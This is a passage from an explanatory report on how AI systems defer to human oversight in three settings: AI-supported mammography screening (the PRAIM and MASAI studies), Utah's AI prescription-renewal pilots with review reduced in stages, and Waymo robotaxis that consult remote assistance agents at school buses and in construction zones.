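Deferral helped partly because the AI's score was a good guide to its reliability. Given one random cancer and one random normal examination, the AI scored the cancer higher 95.1% of the time. Among the examinations it did not defer, this rose to 98.2%. It also helped that the AI and the radiologists missed different cancers, since the safety net can recover only cancers that the radiologist missed and the AI caught. Out of 1,000 cancers, a single radiologist missed about 128. At the lower threshold, the AI would wrongly clear about 30, some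 of which the radiologist would have missed anyway, but the safety net would recover enough of the radiologist's other misses for a net gain of 26.

However, the only cancers in the study's data were those that at least one of two radiologists had found, so the study cannot show how the AI would have treated the hardest cases, which both missed. The study was also a simulation in which radiologists accepted every classification the AI was confident about. Vara, the company that makes the AI, funded the work and employed several of the researchers.

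### PRAIM: radiologists who chose when to use the AI

Vara's system then went into routine use at 12 German screening sites. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 119 radiologists and more than 460,000 women at those sites from July 2021 to February 2023. The study, called PRAIM, was designed more cautiously than the simulation, because radiologists still read every examination. The AI tagged 57% of examinations as "normal". If a radiologist judged an examination unsuspicious but the AI's score was above the upper threshold, the software displayed a warning and marked the suspicious area. The radiologist could accept or reject the warning. The warning appeared only after the radiologist's first judgement, which left less room for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's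 advice without enough checking.

Among the 260,739 women in the AI group, 3,959 examinations scored high enough to trigger the safety net. Radiologists saw a warning in 2,233 cases and accepted it in 1,077. The accepted warnings led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or about one cancer for every 11 warnings shown. Eisemann and colleagues say these cancers would otherwise have gone undetected, although the second radiologist might have caught some of them. The 1,156 rejected warnings may include further cancers, which only later follow-up can reveal.

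Overall, the study reports 6.7 cancers found per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recall rates were about the same in both groups. But the groups were not random, because radiologists chose whether to open each examination in Vara's software and could see the "normal" tags in the worklist before choosing. Some read the tagged examinations there, then switched to their usual software for the rest, which had better tools for difficult images. The AI group therefore received more of the easy cases.

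The researchers had to change their analysis plan. For each examination they estimated how likely it was to end up in the AI group, given who read it and whether the AI had tagged it as normal. They then gave the most weight to examinations that could easily have gone either way. The adjustment matters a great deal:

| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
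| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

More than half of the reported gain in detection comes from the adjustment, and the finding that recalls did not rise depends entirely on it. The adjustment is reasonable because some radiologists recall far more women than others, and the result held under several alternative methods. But it cannot correct for unrecorded reasons why a radiologist chose to use the software, such as how difficult an image looked.

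About 60% of the extra cancers (one per 1,000 women) were in situ, meaning the abnormal cells had not spread into surrounding tissue. Some in situ cancers never become dangerous, and finding those exposes women to treatment they do not need.

### MASAI: a randomised trial

In a Swedish trial called MASAI, no one chose which women's images would be read with AI. After the images were taken, software randomly assigned each of 105,934 women to either standard reading by two radiologists or AI-supported reading. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure.

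1. An AI product called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist read examinations with scores from 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.
3. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious areas, which radiologists were told to look at only after their own first reading.
4. If the AI failed to produce a score, the examination went to standard double reading.

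The AI therefore never cleared anyone and only determined how many radiologists would read the images. The designers showed radiologists the AI's score as they read, hoping it would make them more alert to cancer in high-risk images and less prone to false alarms in low-risk ones. The team had agreed in advance that they could stop the trial if single reading cut detection to 3 cancers per 1,000 women among the first 80,000 participants. The detection rate in the AI group was 6.1 per 1,000.

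Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* that the full trial found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without. False positives were almost equal, at 772 with AI and 765 without. Radiologists did 61,248 readings in the AI group, 44% fewer than the 109,692 in the other group.

The main test was the rate of interval cancers, those diagnosed between a normal screening result and the next screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

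MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to show that the new method is not much worse than the old one. The researchers had decided to accept up to 20% more interval cancers with AI-supported reading, given the work it would save. The upper limit of the confidence interval was 18% more, just inside that margin. This is good evidence against a large deterioration, but an 18% increase would still mean about 32 additional interval cancers per 100,000 women.

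The trial does not show that AI reduces interval cancers, because the confidence interval includes 1, the value for no difference. But ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports a 12% reduction as a finding. The researchers, quoted in Hall's *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (2026), acknowledge that the trial was too small to show superiority.

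Sensitivity rose significantly with AI, from 73.8% to 80.5%, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Sensitivity here means the cancers found at screening as a share of those cancers plus the interval cancers. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would probably have come to light at a later screening or never. Finding a cancer earlier may save a life, but finding one that would never have come to light does harm, and both raise the measured sensitivity. It is somewhat reassuring that none of the additional in situ cancers of the main type were low-grade, but among invasive cancers the largest increase was in the lowest grade. Later screening rounds should help to show how many of the extra cancers were of each kind.

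### Cancers with low scores

The AI's scores concentrated the cancers strikingly well, as the first analysis of the AI group shows:

| AI score | Women | Cancers found | Women per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

If the AI had cleared everyone with a score of 7 or below, six women with cancer would have received a normal result. The single radiologist found these cancers, which took about 100 hours of radiologist time per cancer at the 50 readings an hour that Lång and colleagues assume.

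There is a serious argument for spending those hours elsewhere. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if the AI's "normal" tags had been final in PRAIM, radiologists would have had 57% less to read and the AI group would still have found 16.7% more cancers than the comparison group. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian study of past examinations in which a similar scheme cut human reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. But MASAI did not test such a scheme. Gommers told ecancer that the trial "does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI", since at least one radiologist read every examination.

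Radiologists also miss some of the cancers that the AI scores low, and these appear later as interval cancers. A better AI may not help much with these. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a Norwegian comparison, found that a newer version of the AI gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1% for the version used in MASAI. For interval cancers, the share stayed at about 45%. Lång and colleagues cite research in which only 20–30% of interval cancers had looked highly suspicious on the previous mammogram. In many of the other cases, the mammogram may not contain the information needed to detect the cancer.

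In December, Hall (2026) reported on a Swedish trial called ScreenTrustMRI in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*. An AI picked out 1,315 women who had normal mammograms but a high predicted risk, and researchers compared those who had an additional MRI with those who did not. Over 27 months, interval cancers and cancers found at a relatively late stage occurred in 4.8 per 1,000 women with MRI and 26.1 per 1,000 without. Because the AI had selected both groups, the trial shows the value of MRI for these women, but not whether the AI selects better than another method would.

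### Reading after a "normal" label

A low score could also make the radiologist less careful, which would weaken the only remaining check. In PRAIM, radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged as normal and 30 seconds on those without a tag. The difference is not worrying in itself, since normal images are easier to read and saving time was part of the purpose.

The cancers found among tagged examinations are more informative, because the AI also scored the comparison group, whose radiologists did not read in the AI-supported software. Radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 tagged examinations in the AI group (about 13 per 100,000) and 25 among 107,164 in the comparison group (about 23 per 100,000). Less careful reading would produce this pattern, but so could chance or the radiologists' choice of which examinations to open in which software. Radiologists in the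 AI group also recalled a slightly higher share of women with tagged examinations, which does not suggest carelessness. Even if the tag caused the whole difference, it would account for about 16 missed cancers, far fewer than the 204 cancers found after radiologists accepted the AI's warnings.

These radiologists were still new to the system. Lång and colleagues warn that good results could lead radiologists to rely too much on the AI over time.

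### Which women the results cover

Both studies compared results within the groups they could identify. In PRAIM, detection was 12% to 23% higher with AI in every group defined by age, breast density or screening round, though for some groups the confidence interval included no change. Dense tissue can hide a tumour on a mammogram, so an AI might well miss cancers in women who have it. In MASAI, sensitivity among women with extremely dense breasts was 71.1% with AI and 60% without. False positives were somewhat more common with AI among women aged 60 and over.

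The results were less favourable for invasive lobular cancer, a type that can be hard to see on a mammogram. In MASAI, screening detected 31 such cancers with AI and 40 without. The difference may be due to chance, but a smaller Spanish study cited by Hernström and colleagues found a difference in the same direction.

MASAI did not record race or ethnicity, because Swedish clinics do not routinely collect them for privacy reasons. Up to 35% of the women invited had an immigrant background, so the AI could have failed in one ethnic group without the trial data showing it. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's AI on 115,973 mammograms from five NHS screening services in Britain and found no systematic differences between demographic groups. This is slightly reassuring, but MASAI used a different AI, which may have different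 weaknesses.

MASAI also used one AI product, one make of X-ray machine and 16 mostly experienced radiologists at one centre. Unlike the protection of the taxiing aircraft, the evidence from MASAI depends on the particular AI model, as well as its thresholds and the radiologists who used it. A new version could make the result better or worse. Lång and colleagues plan to keep the trial's mammograms to test later versions, but those tests cannot show how radiologists would respond to the new scores.

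### Adoption and new trials in 2026

Although these questions remain open, many Swedish regions have started using AI-supported screening, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. In it, Lång calls the bar to getting started "rather low" because programmes mainly need to add software to existing systems. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, describes the fall in interval cancers as nonsignificant but still concludes that MASAI confirms a role for AI-supported reading.

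Calibrating and monitoring the software may be harder than installing it. When researchers ran Google's AI on 9,266 current cases at 12 British sites, without letting it affect anyone's care, they found a distribution shift. They had to reset the threshold because the old one would no longer have given their chosen balance of missed cancers and false alarms. Lång has also called for continuous monitoring wherever programmes introduce AI.

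A much larger British trial began in November 2026, as Euronews' *Can AI help detect breast cancer faster?* (2026) reported. It will include about 700,000 women at 30 sites. Yesil's *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (2026) reports that it will test whether AI can replace the second radiologist. The trial goes further than MASAI, where two radiologists still read the examinations with the highest scores.

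## AI prescriptions in Utah, with supervision that loosens in stages

In the MASAI trial, a radiologist read every mammogram, including those with the lowest scores. Utah is trying a bolder approach with AI prescriptions, reducing doctors' supervision in stages. Doctors first approve each of the AI's decisions before it takes effect, then review decisions only afterwards, and eventually review just a sample.

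American law reserves prescribing for licensed professionals, but Utah has a "regulatory sandbox", a programme that temporarily suspends particular rules for one company. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office needs the consent of the agency that regulates the industry to suspend a rule. Since January 2026, an AI from the company Doctronic has handled prescription renewals under this programme, for $4 each. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health announced that the state had authorised a pilot in which its AI issues new prescriptions for acne.

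Doctronic argued in its proposal to the state that all but five of Utah's counties are short of primary care doctors in at least some areas, and that clinicians often renew prescriptions without contact with the patient. People who cannot get a renewal may stop taking their medicine. A fair evaluation would therefore compare the AI with a busy clinic as well as with a careful consultation.

### Eligible patients, eligible drugs and referral to a doctor

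Doctronic's operating limits are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which both sides signed in October 2025. The AI may renew a Utah resident's prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if the drug is on a list of about 190. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance. After a limited number of renewals, the patient must see a clinician. A renewal request goes through four steps.

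1. The patient proves their identity through an outside service and photographs the pill bottle or an old label.
2. Doctronic matches the name and searches Surescripts, a national prescription database, for a more recent prescription.
3. The AI asks what the drug is for, whether it works, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests.
4. It applies clinical guidelines, then either renews the prescription or sends the case to a doctor.

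A case goes to a doctor if a more recent prescription has a different dose, the information conflicts, the case is clinically complex, or there are signs of a complication from the drug. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor at any point. Renewals from the AI are labelled so that pharmacists can identify them.

All of this depends heavily on what the patient reports. In *JAMA Internal Medicine*, researchers from MIT and other institutions noted that public materials do not show that the system can see laboratory results or doctors' notes. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) quotes their conclusion: "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." A pharmacist quoted in Drug Topics (2026) said that a pharmacist can measure a patient's blood pressure before renewing lisinopril, a drug for high blood pressure, but the AI cannot. A failing kidney could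 be missing from the patient's information, just as programming experience was missing from the history graduate's application, and the request may then look routine.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examines whether the pilot should require access to the patient's health record. It weighs the advantages of access against how much information American clinicians usually have when they renew prescriptions.

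### Liability and reports to the state

Utah's licensing division agreed not to act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice. It also agreed not to discipline a doctor whose only role in a renewal is being the named prescriber. Patients keep their right to sue, and Doctronic has to cover any claims against the state. The company says it has malpractice insurance for its AI, but Michelle Mello, quoted in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, says the courts have not yet worked out liability.

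Patients may find it difficult to use their right to sue. Doctronic's terms of service cap damages, require individual arbitration and deny that any doctor–patient relationship exists, according to the *JAMA Internal Medicine* article. The state also released the company from the usual duty to give patients their medical records, although Doctronic must log every decision for possible review.

Nolla's contract is stricter on this point. *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026) bars the company's terms of service from excluding or limiting its liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's outputs. Nolla must also submit those terms to the state before launch.

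Doctronic reports monthly on how many requests the AI accepted and denied, how often doctors agreed with it, user complaints and a random selection of cases. It must also report any harm to a patient's health "of which Participant becomes aware". A patient who ends up in hospital may never tell Doctronic, so an absence of reports is weak evidence of safety. The state can end the agreement at any time and for any reason.

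### What each stage can reveal

Bruce (2026) describes Nolla's three stages in the Becker's Hospital Review article *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. Doctronic's agreement has the same structure with larger numbers.

| | Doctronic | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor approves each prescription before issue | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| A doctor reviews each decision afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to the 500th patient |
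| A doctor reviews a sample | 5–10% each month | A weekly sample |

In the first stage, the doctor can stop a mistake before it reaches a patient, but in the second, the doctor can only correct it afterwards. A later correction still helps if the wrong drug does its damage over weeks, but not if the first tablet causes an allergic reaction. Doctronic's agreement lists the measures for each stage, such as how often doctors agree with the AI. It does not set the score needed to move to the next stage.

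Suppose that the AI makes a serious error with probability $p$ for each patient, independently, and that reviewers recognise every such error. The chance of seeing none among $n$ patients is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that a clean record leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The same formula gives the chance that a harm striking one patient in 5,000 will appear at least once during the review.

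| Patients reviewed | Highest plausible rate if no serious error appears | Chance of seeing a 1-in-5,000 harm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 2% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 5% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 9.5% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 22% |
| 15,000 | 0.02% | 95% |

The first stage is good for finding common faults. An error that affects one patient in 20 is almost certain to appear among the first 100. But even if 500 patients are treated without a serious error, the true rate of such errors could still be about one in 170. A harm that affects one patient in 5,000 will probably not appear until long after doctors have stopped checking every case.

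These figures are optimistic because reviewers miss errors. If a doctor notices only half of them, the plausible rates in the table double. Automation bias would make doctors miss more, and some harms come from facts that are not in the file. Errors also cluster in particular kinds of patient. If the AI fails every patient with a trait that one in 1,000 people have, there is a 61% chance that none of the first 500 patients will have it.

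The agreement refers to the first 250 patients overall, but *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, an account by the law firm Dinsmore, describes 250 renewals for each class of drug. The difference matters because a count of 250 across all drugs might include only a handful of patients on blood thinners. The agreement also provides for regular updates to the system, but its schedule has no step that returns an updated version to the first stage.

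### The drug list as a safeguard

Nolla's AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. If it picks the wrong one, the usual result is irritation or acne that doesn't improve. The list excludes isotretinoin, an acne drug taken by mouth that can cause severe birth defects. Ordinary software can check each prescription against the list and block anything else, so nobody has to review thousands of cases to establish that the AI will not prescribe isotretinoin. Engineers can guarantee that the AI "prescribes only from this list" because that is an exact specification, whereas "prescribes safely" is not. The list limits how much damage an undetected error can do, though it does not make errors rarer, so it can protect patients from harms too rare for the review to find.

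This argument is weaker for Doctronic. Mello considers most of its 190 drugs low risk, and many are as mild as vitamin D or allergy tablets. But the list also includes apixaban and rivaroxaban, blood thinners that can cause dangerous bleeding, and flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms but can also cause them. Levothyroxine, which treats an underactive thyroid, requires blood tests for safe use. A rare error with drugs like these could be serious, and the review is unlikely to find it in time.

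### Sampling at random or by risk

Once doctors stop reading every case, how they choose which cases to review matters a great deal. In an invented example, the AI renews 10,000 prescriptions a year, two of the renewals do serious harm, and doctors have time to review 1,000. A random sample of that size has a 19% chance of including at least one of the two harmful renewals.

Now suppose 500 of the renewals are recognisably riskier, perhaps because the patients are old and take blood thinners, and each harmful renewal has an 80% chance of being among them. If the doctors review all 500 and a random 500 of the rest, the chance that they review at least one harmful renewal rises to 96% for the same amount of work.

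Random sampling also gives an unbiased estimate of the overall error rate, whereas a sample chosen by risk exaggerates the rate unless analysts correct for it. In this example, they would have to count each error among the 500 lower-risk cases 19 times, because those cases represent 9,500. Choosing by risk also works only for dangers that someone has foreseen and that appear in the records, so the random half of the sample is meant to catch the others.

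Doctronic's third stage combines a monthly sample, which the state describes as random, with a quarterly analysis of the cases that went to a doctor. The quarterly analysis is less useful because the AI has already identified those cases as difficult. The more dangerous errors are likely to be among the renewals it approved without referring them to a doctor. A language model also checks every conversation, but it may have the same weaknesses as the AI it is checking.

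### Results and a security test

After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic's own analysis rated the disagreements between its AI and its doctors as "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, which it planned to measure in later stages.

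Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that over the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The AI sent the other 28% to a doctor, according to TechTarget. So in six or seven of every 100 requests, the AI recommended a renewal that the reviewing doctor did not agree with. Those doctors worked for Doctronic, and the number of cases was small.

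Nonalgorithmic, citing the Utah Investigative Journalism Project and the radio station KUER, reports that the pilot had received 2,317 requests by September and that the AI had completed fewer than 600 of them. Doctronic claims 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events. But with fewer than 600 renewals, adverse events could still occur at a true rate of about one in 200 even if none have been seen. Where a doctor checked the renewal first, the doctor also deserves part of the credit for the lack of adverse events. At this pace the pilot would need more than 18 years to reach the 15,000 renewals in the last row of the table.

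Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing the data for the state. They flagged 13 renewals for safety concerns where both reviewing doctors disagreed with the AI. If they looked only at renewals the AI had completed, they flagged more than 2% of those. A flagged renewal did not necessarily hurt anyone, but that rate is well above what a reader might expect from a claim of "no adverse events".

The state has also received the results of a red-teaming exercise, in which outside testers tried to make the system misbehave and found potential vulnerabilities. The AI office concluded that the safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely and that hard stops prevent the system from dispensing controlled substances without authority. Here too, a fixed limit helps more than review, because a low error rate among ordinary patients is little reassurance against someone looking for the rare conversation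 that tricks the AI.

### Objections from doctors

In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The board had learned of the agreement only after the system was in use. The members argued that every refill requires a clinical reassessment, and that patients who go without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

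The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a doctor was still approving every renewal. It also invited the board to examine the data as they came in. The doctors' approval of every renewal was a good reason not to stop the pilot in April, but that reason will no longer apply once the second stage begins. In July, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported that the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon, and that none of the five AI specialists overseeing the programme was a doctor.

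The American College of Physicians objected particularly to the later stages. It argued that agreement between the AI and reviewing doctors does not by itself show that the AI can safely work independently. The objection is sound, because an agreement rate does not measure how serious the errors are.

Doctronic's best reply is that human renewals are often cursory too. The AI may ask more questions than a hurried clinic does and make fewer mistakes. The pilot cannot settle this because it has no comparison group of patients who renewed in the usual way, as a randomised trial would have. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Perrone that he does not oppose AI prescribing but wants it to meet standards as rigorous as those for human doctors.

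Utah strengthened outside scrutiny in October, when it announced independent evaluators along with its new pilots (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). The range of drugs is also growing. The state has allowed another company, Legion Health, to renew some psychiatric medicines. Doctronic's chief executive, Matt Pavelle, told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that AI could soon prescribe for strep throat and recurrent urinary infections. Mello warns that approving one use of AI in healthcare can quickly lead to much wider use than anyone first intended. Each drug added to the list changes the worst harm an undetected error can cause, so a good record with the old list is not enough to justify the addition.

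## Robotaxis that ask people for help at school buses and in a blackout

Waymo, part of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in American cities. In Utah's prescription pilots, a doctor approved each of the AI's first decisions, but nobody could approve every turn and stop of a moving car in time. Instead, the car's software can send a question to a person in a distant office when a situation is unclear. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 of these people were on duty at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars.

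Having robotaxis ask people for help has failed in two opposite ways. In Austin, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus drove on because a person gave it the wrong answer. In San Francisco, during a power cut, robotaxis stood still in the road because too many were waiting for answers at once.

### Operating limits and a safe place to stop

A robotaxi's operating limits, which engineers call its operational design domain, may restrict it to particular districts, types of road or kinds of weather. Waymo describes its system as Level 4 on a scale published by the engineering body SAE International. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, explains in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) that a Level 4 car does all the driving itself, but only within its limits.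 Nobody has to take over when something fails, so the car must be able to stop safely by itself.

Reaching this stable stop, called the minimal risk condition, is harder than halting a taxiing aircraft, because a car that stops in the middle of a junction creates a new hazard. A robotaxi may have to keep driving with the problem unresolved until it finds a shoulder or a parking space.

Like Nolla's list of acne drugs, many operating limits are simple enough for ordinary software to enforce. It can use a map to keep a car off freeways and a clock to keep it parked during school hours. But a rule such as "stay out of construction zones" works only if the learned model recognises a construction zone, which it may fail to do.

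### Advice from a distance

Remote assistance means that people at a distance answer an automated vehicle's questions without driving it. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from letters that seven companies wrote in early 2026 to Edward Markey, an American senator who was investigating the practice. Waymo's letter to Markey describes roughly this sequence:

1. The car's software meets an ambiguous situation and sends a request, sometimes even when it could confidently proceed.
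2. The system assigns the request to a free agent who has the right certificate for that kind of question.
3. The agent looks at the scene and answers the question or suggests a path, on average within seconds.
4. Meanwhile the car keeps making its own decisions. Waymo says that in the vast majority of cases it settles the question before the agent replies.
5. If advice does arrive, the software can use it or reject it.

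In one of Waymo's examples, an agent suggested a path around an obstacle, but the car waited before taking it because a cyclist was about to cross that path. The agents do not watch cars continuously and cannot steer them. A specialist team in the United States has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but by February nobody had used it outside training. Tesla's operators, by contrast, can take direct control of a stuck car at up to 10 mph as a last resort.

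Remote advice depends much less on a fast, reliable connection than remote driving does. A signal takes about 150 milliseconds to travel between a Waymo car and an American office, and about 250 milliseconds for the two offices in the Philippines where half the agents work. Such a delay would be dangerous for someone steering around a pedestrian but hardly matters to someone answering a question. If the connection fails, the car is supposed to find somewhere to pull over. Aurora, which operates driverless lorries, has a similar rule for when an agent does not respond. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) gives the example of a lorry pulling safely off the freeway.

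Markey also asked how often the cars request help and how often the answer changes what a car does. All seven companies refused to say, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Waymo called the figures trade secrets and said the raw number of requests is not material to judging its driving system, since most requests need no answer. That is a fair point about the quality of the driving, but judging whether 70 agents are enough for 3,000 cars requires knowing how many requests they have to answer on a normal day and on a bad one.

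### Stopped school buses

When an American school bus stops to pick up or drop off children, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign on an arm. Other drivers, including oncoming drivers on an undivided road, must stop and wait until the bus has finished.

*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, describes an incident in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. A Waymo car approached a stopped school bus from a side street, facing the bus's right-hand side. The car stopped, then edged right to avoid the corner of the bus, turned left across the front of it, and drove away along its other side, past the extended stop arm, while children were getting off nearby.

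Someone filmed it, and on 17 October NHTSA opened an inquiry. The agency had a single media report and no record of any injury, but it judged that similar earlier incidents were highly likely. This was sound reasoning, because Waymo's cars shared the same driving system and were covering about two million miles a week, so a mistake one of them made in ordinary traffic was unlikely to be unique.

Waymo finished updating its cars on 17 November and filed a recall on 10 December. A software recall of this kind is a formal notice to the regulator of a defect and its remedy. No cars go back to a workshop, and in this case every car already had the remedy. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the defect was that cars stopped or stopping for a school bus would set off again before the bus had switched off its lights or withdrawn its stop arm. The software could therefore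 recognise that it should stop for a bus, but could not reliably recognise when it was allowed to go.

According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, Waymo believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations. However, the Austin school district told NHTSA that five more incidents had occurred in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software, although some may have happened before the update reached every car. The district asked Waymo to stay away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times until Waymo could ensure that its cars would obey the law, but Waymo refused. Education Week (2026) reported that Atlanta's schools made a similar request.

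The schools were asking for a temporary operating limit, which would have been easy to enforce and would have protected children whatever the cause of the failures. But school buses stop on ordinary streets all over a city, so to avoid them altogether, Waymo might have had to suspend much of its service twice a day, when many people want a taxi. Waymo relied on the software fix instead.

### A wrong answer in Austin

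At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up pupils on East Oltorf Street in Austin, an undivided road with two through lanes in each direction. The bus's red lights were flashing and both its stop arms were out. The NTSB's preliminary account of the order of events is based on video.

An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for the school bus. Three other cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, a fourth car passed the bus. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus with the stop arms still extended, and the car behind it followed, but there was no crash.

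Deferral made the outcome worse here. The car was already doing the right thing and would have kept doing it if nobody had answered. As with the deferred mammograms, the outcome depended on the person's judgement. The NTSB has not yet determined why the agent said "No".

Markey's office argues that the case casts doubt on the companies' assurance that a car will ignore dangerous advice. The assurance seems reasonable when the car can check the advice itself, since it can refuse a suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist there. But it seems weak when the car asks whether a bus's signals are active, because the car asks when its software is unsure and so has little basis for overruling the answer. Markey's office also asks whether the agent had an American driving licence, a concern prompted mainly by Waymo's use of agents in the Philippines. This agent was in Michigan, so moving all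 the work to the United States would not have prevented the mistake.

A better design would account for the difference in harm between the two possible errors. An agent who wrongly says that the signals are active makes the car wait behind a harmless bus for a minute, but one who wrongly says that they are not may cause it to hit a child. Waymo could keep the car stopped after a single "Yes" but require two agents to answer "No" before it moves. The benefit would be limited because both agents would be looking at the same images and might misread them in the same way. Requiring a second agent would also take more of the agents' time, which was already too scarce in San Francisco.

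### How far the fix worked

By late January the Austin district had counted 23 incidents, some of them after the recall, and the NTSB had opened its own investigation. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA replaced its inquiry with a recall query, which reviews whether the remedy was adequate. The query covers 2,895 cars. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026) puts that at about three quarters of the vehicles the company owns. NHTSA said most of the incidents it had identified happened after the fix was supposedly complete. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) mentions 19 documented violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a pupil was crossing the street.

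Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March". This is compatible with NHTSA's statement, because most of the later incidents may have occurred between November and March. But neither statement is enough to judge the fix.

NHTSA's "most" shows that the update did not end the problem, but the update may still have reduced it. Waymo's mileage doubled from about two million miles a week in October 2025 to about four million in February 2026. At the same error rate per mile, the cars would have passed twice as many buses each week, and by then schools were looking out for them. Waymo's reply relies on an absence of citations, which is only weak evidence of an absence of incidents, as with the lack of reported harm in Utah. A citation requires a camera or a witness, and police who follow it up, and schools were closed for part of the period.

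Good figures for comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers are lacking. In the Austin incident, five other vehicles, presumably all driven by people, passed the same bus, which makes Waymo's claim to be better than human drivers believable. But this doesn't show how often people pass stopped school buses, since the NTSB examined that morning only because a Waymo car had done so. A proper comparison would need the number of stopped buses each kind of driver encountered and the share each passed illegally. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that even the total number of Waymo incidents is confidential in NHTSA's filing.

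### Withdrawal from freeways

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in 2025, and by November 2026 it did so in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The cars had trouble with roadworks. Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), lists 13 cases from the spring.

In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five more on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned of and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that closed off a lane, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway.

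The first version of the recall notice, dated 17 June, promised an update once a remedy was in place. Waymo started installing new software on 16 June and began returning to freeways on 25 June. In late July, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reported on the return. The new software recognised construction zones better, gave them higher priority, and slowed the car when it detected a possible one. Slowing down is a sensible fallback, but it depends on the same kind of recognition that had failed in May, so it does not help if the car fails to detect the cones.

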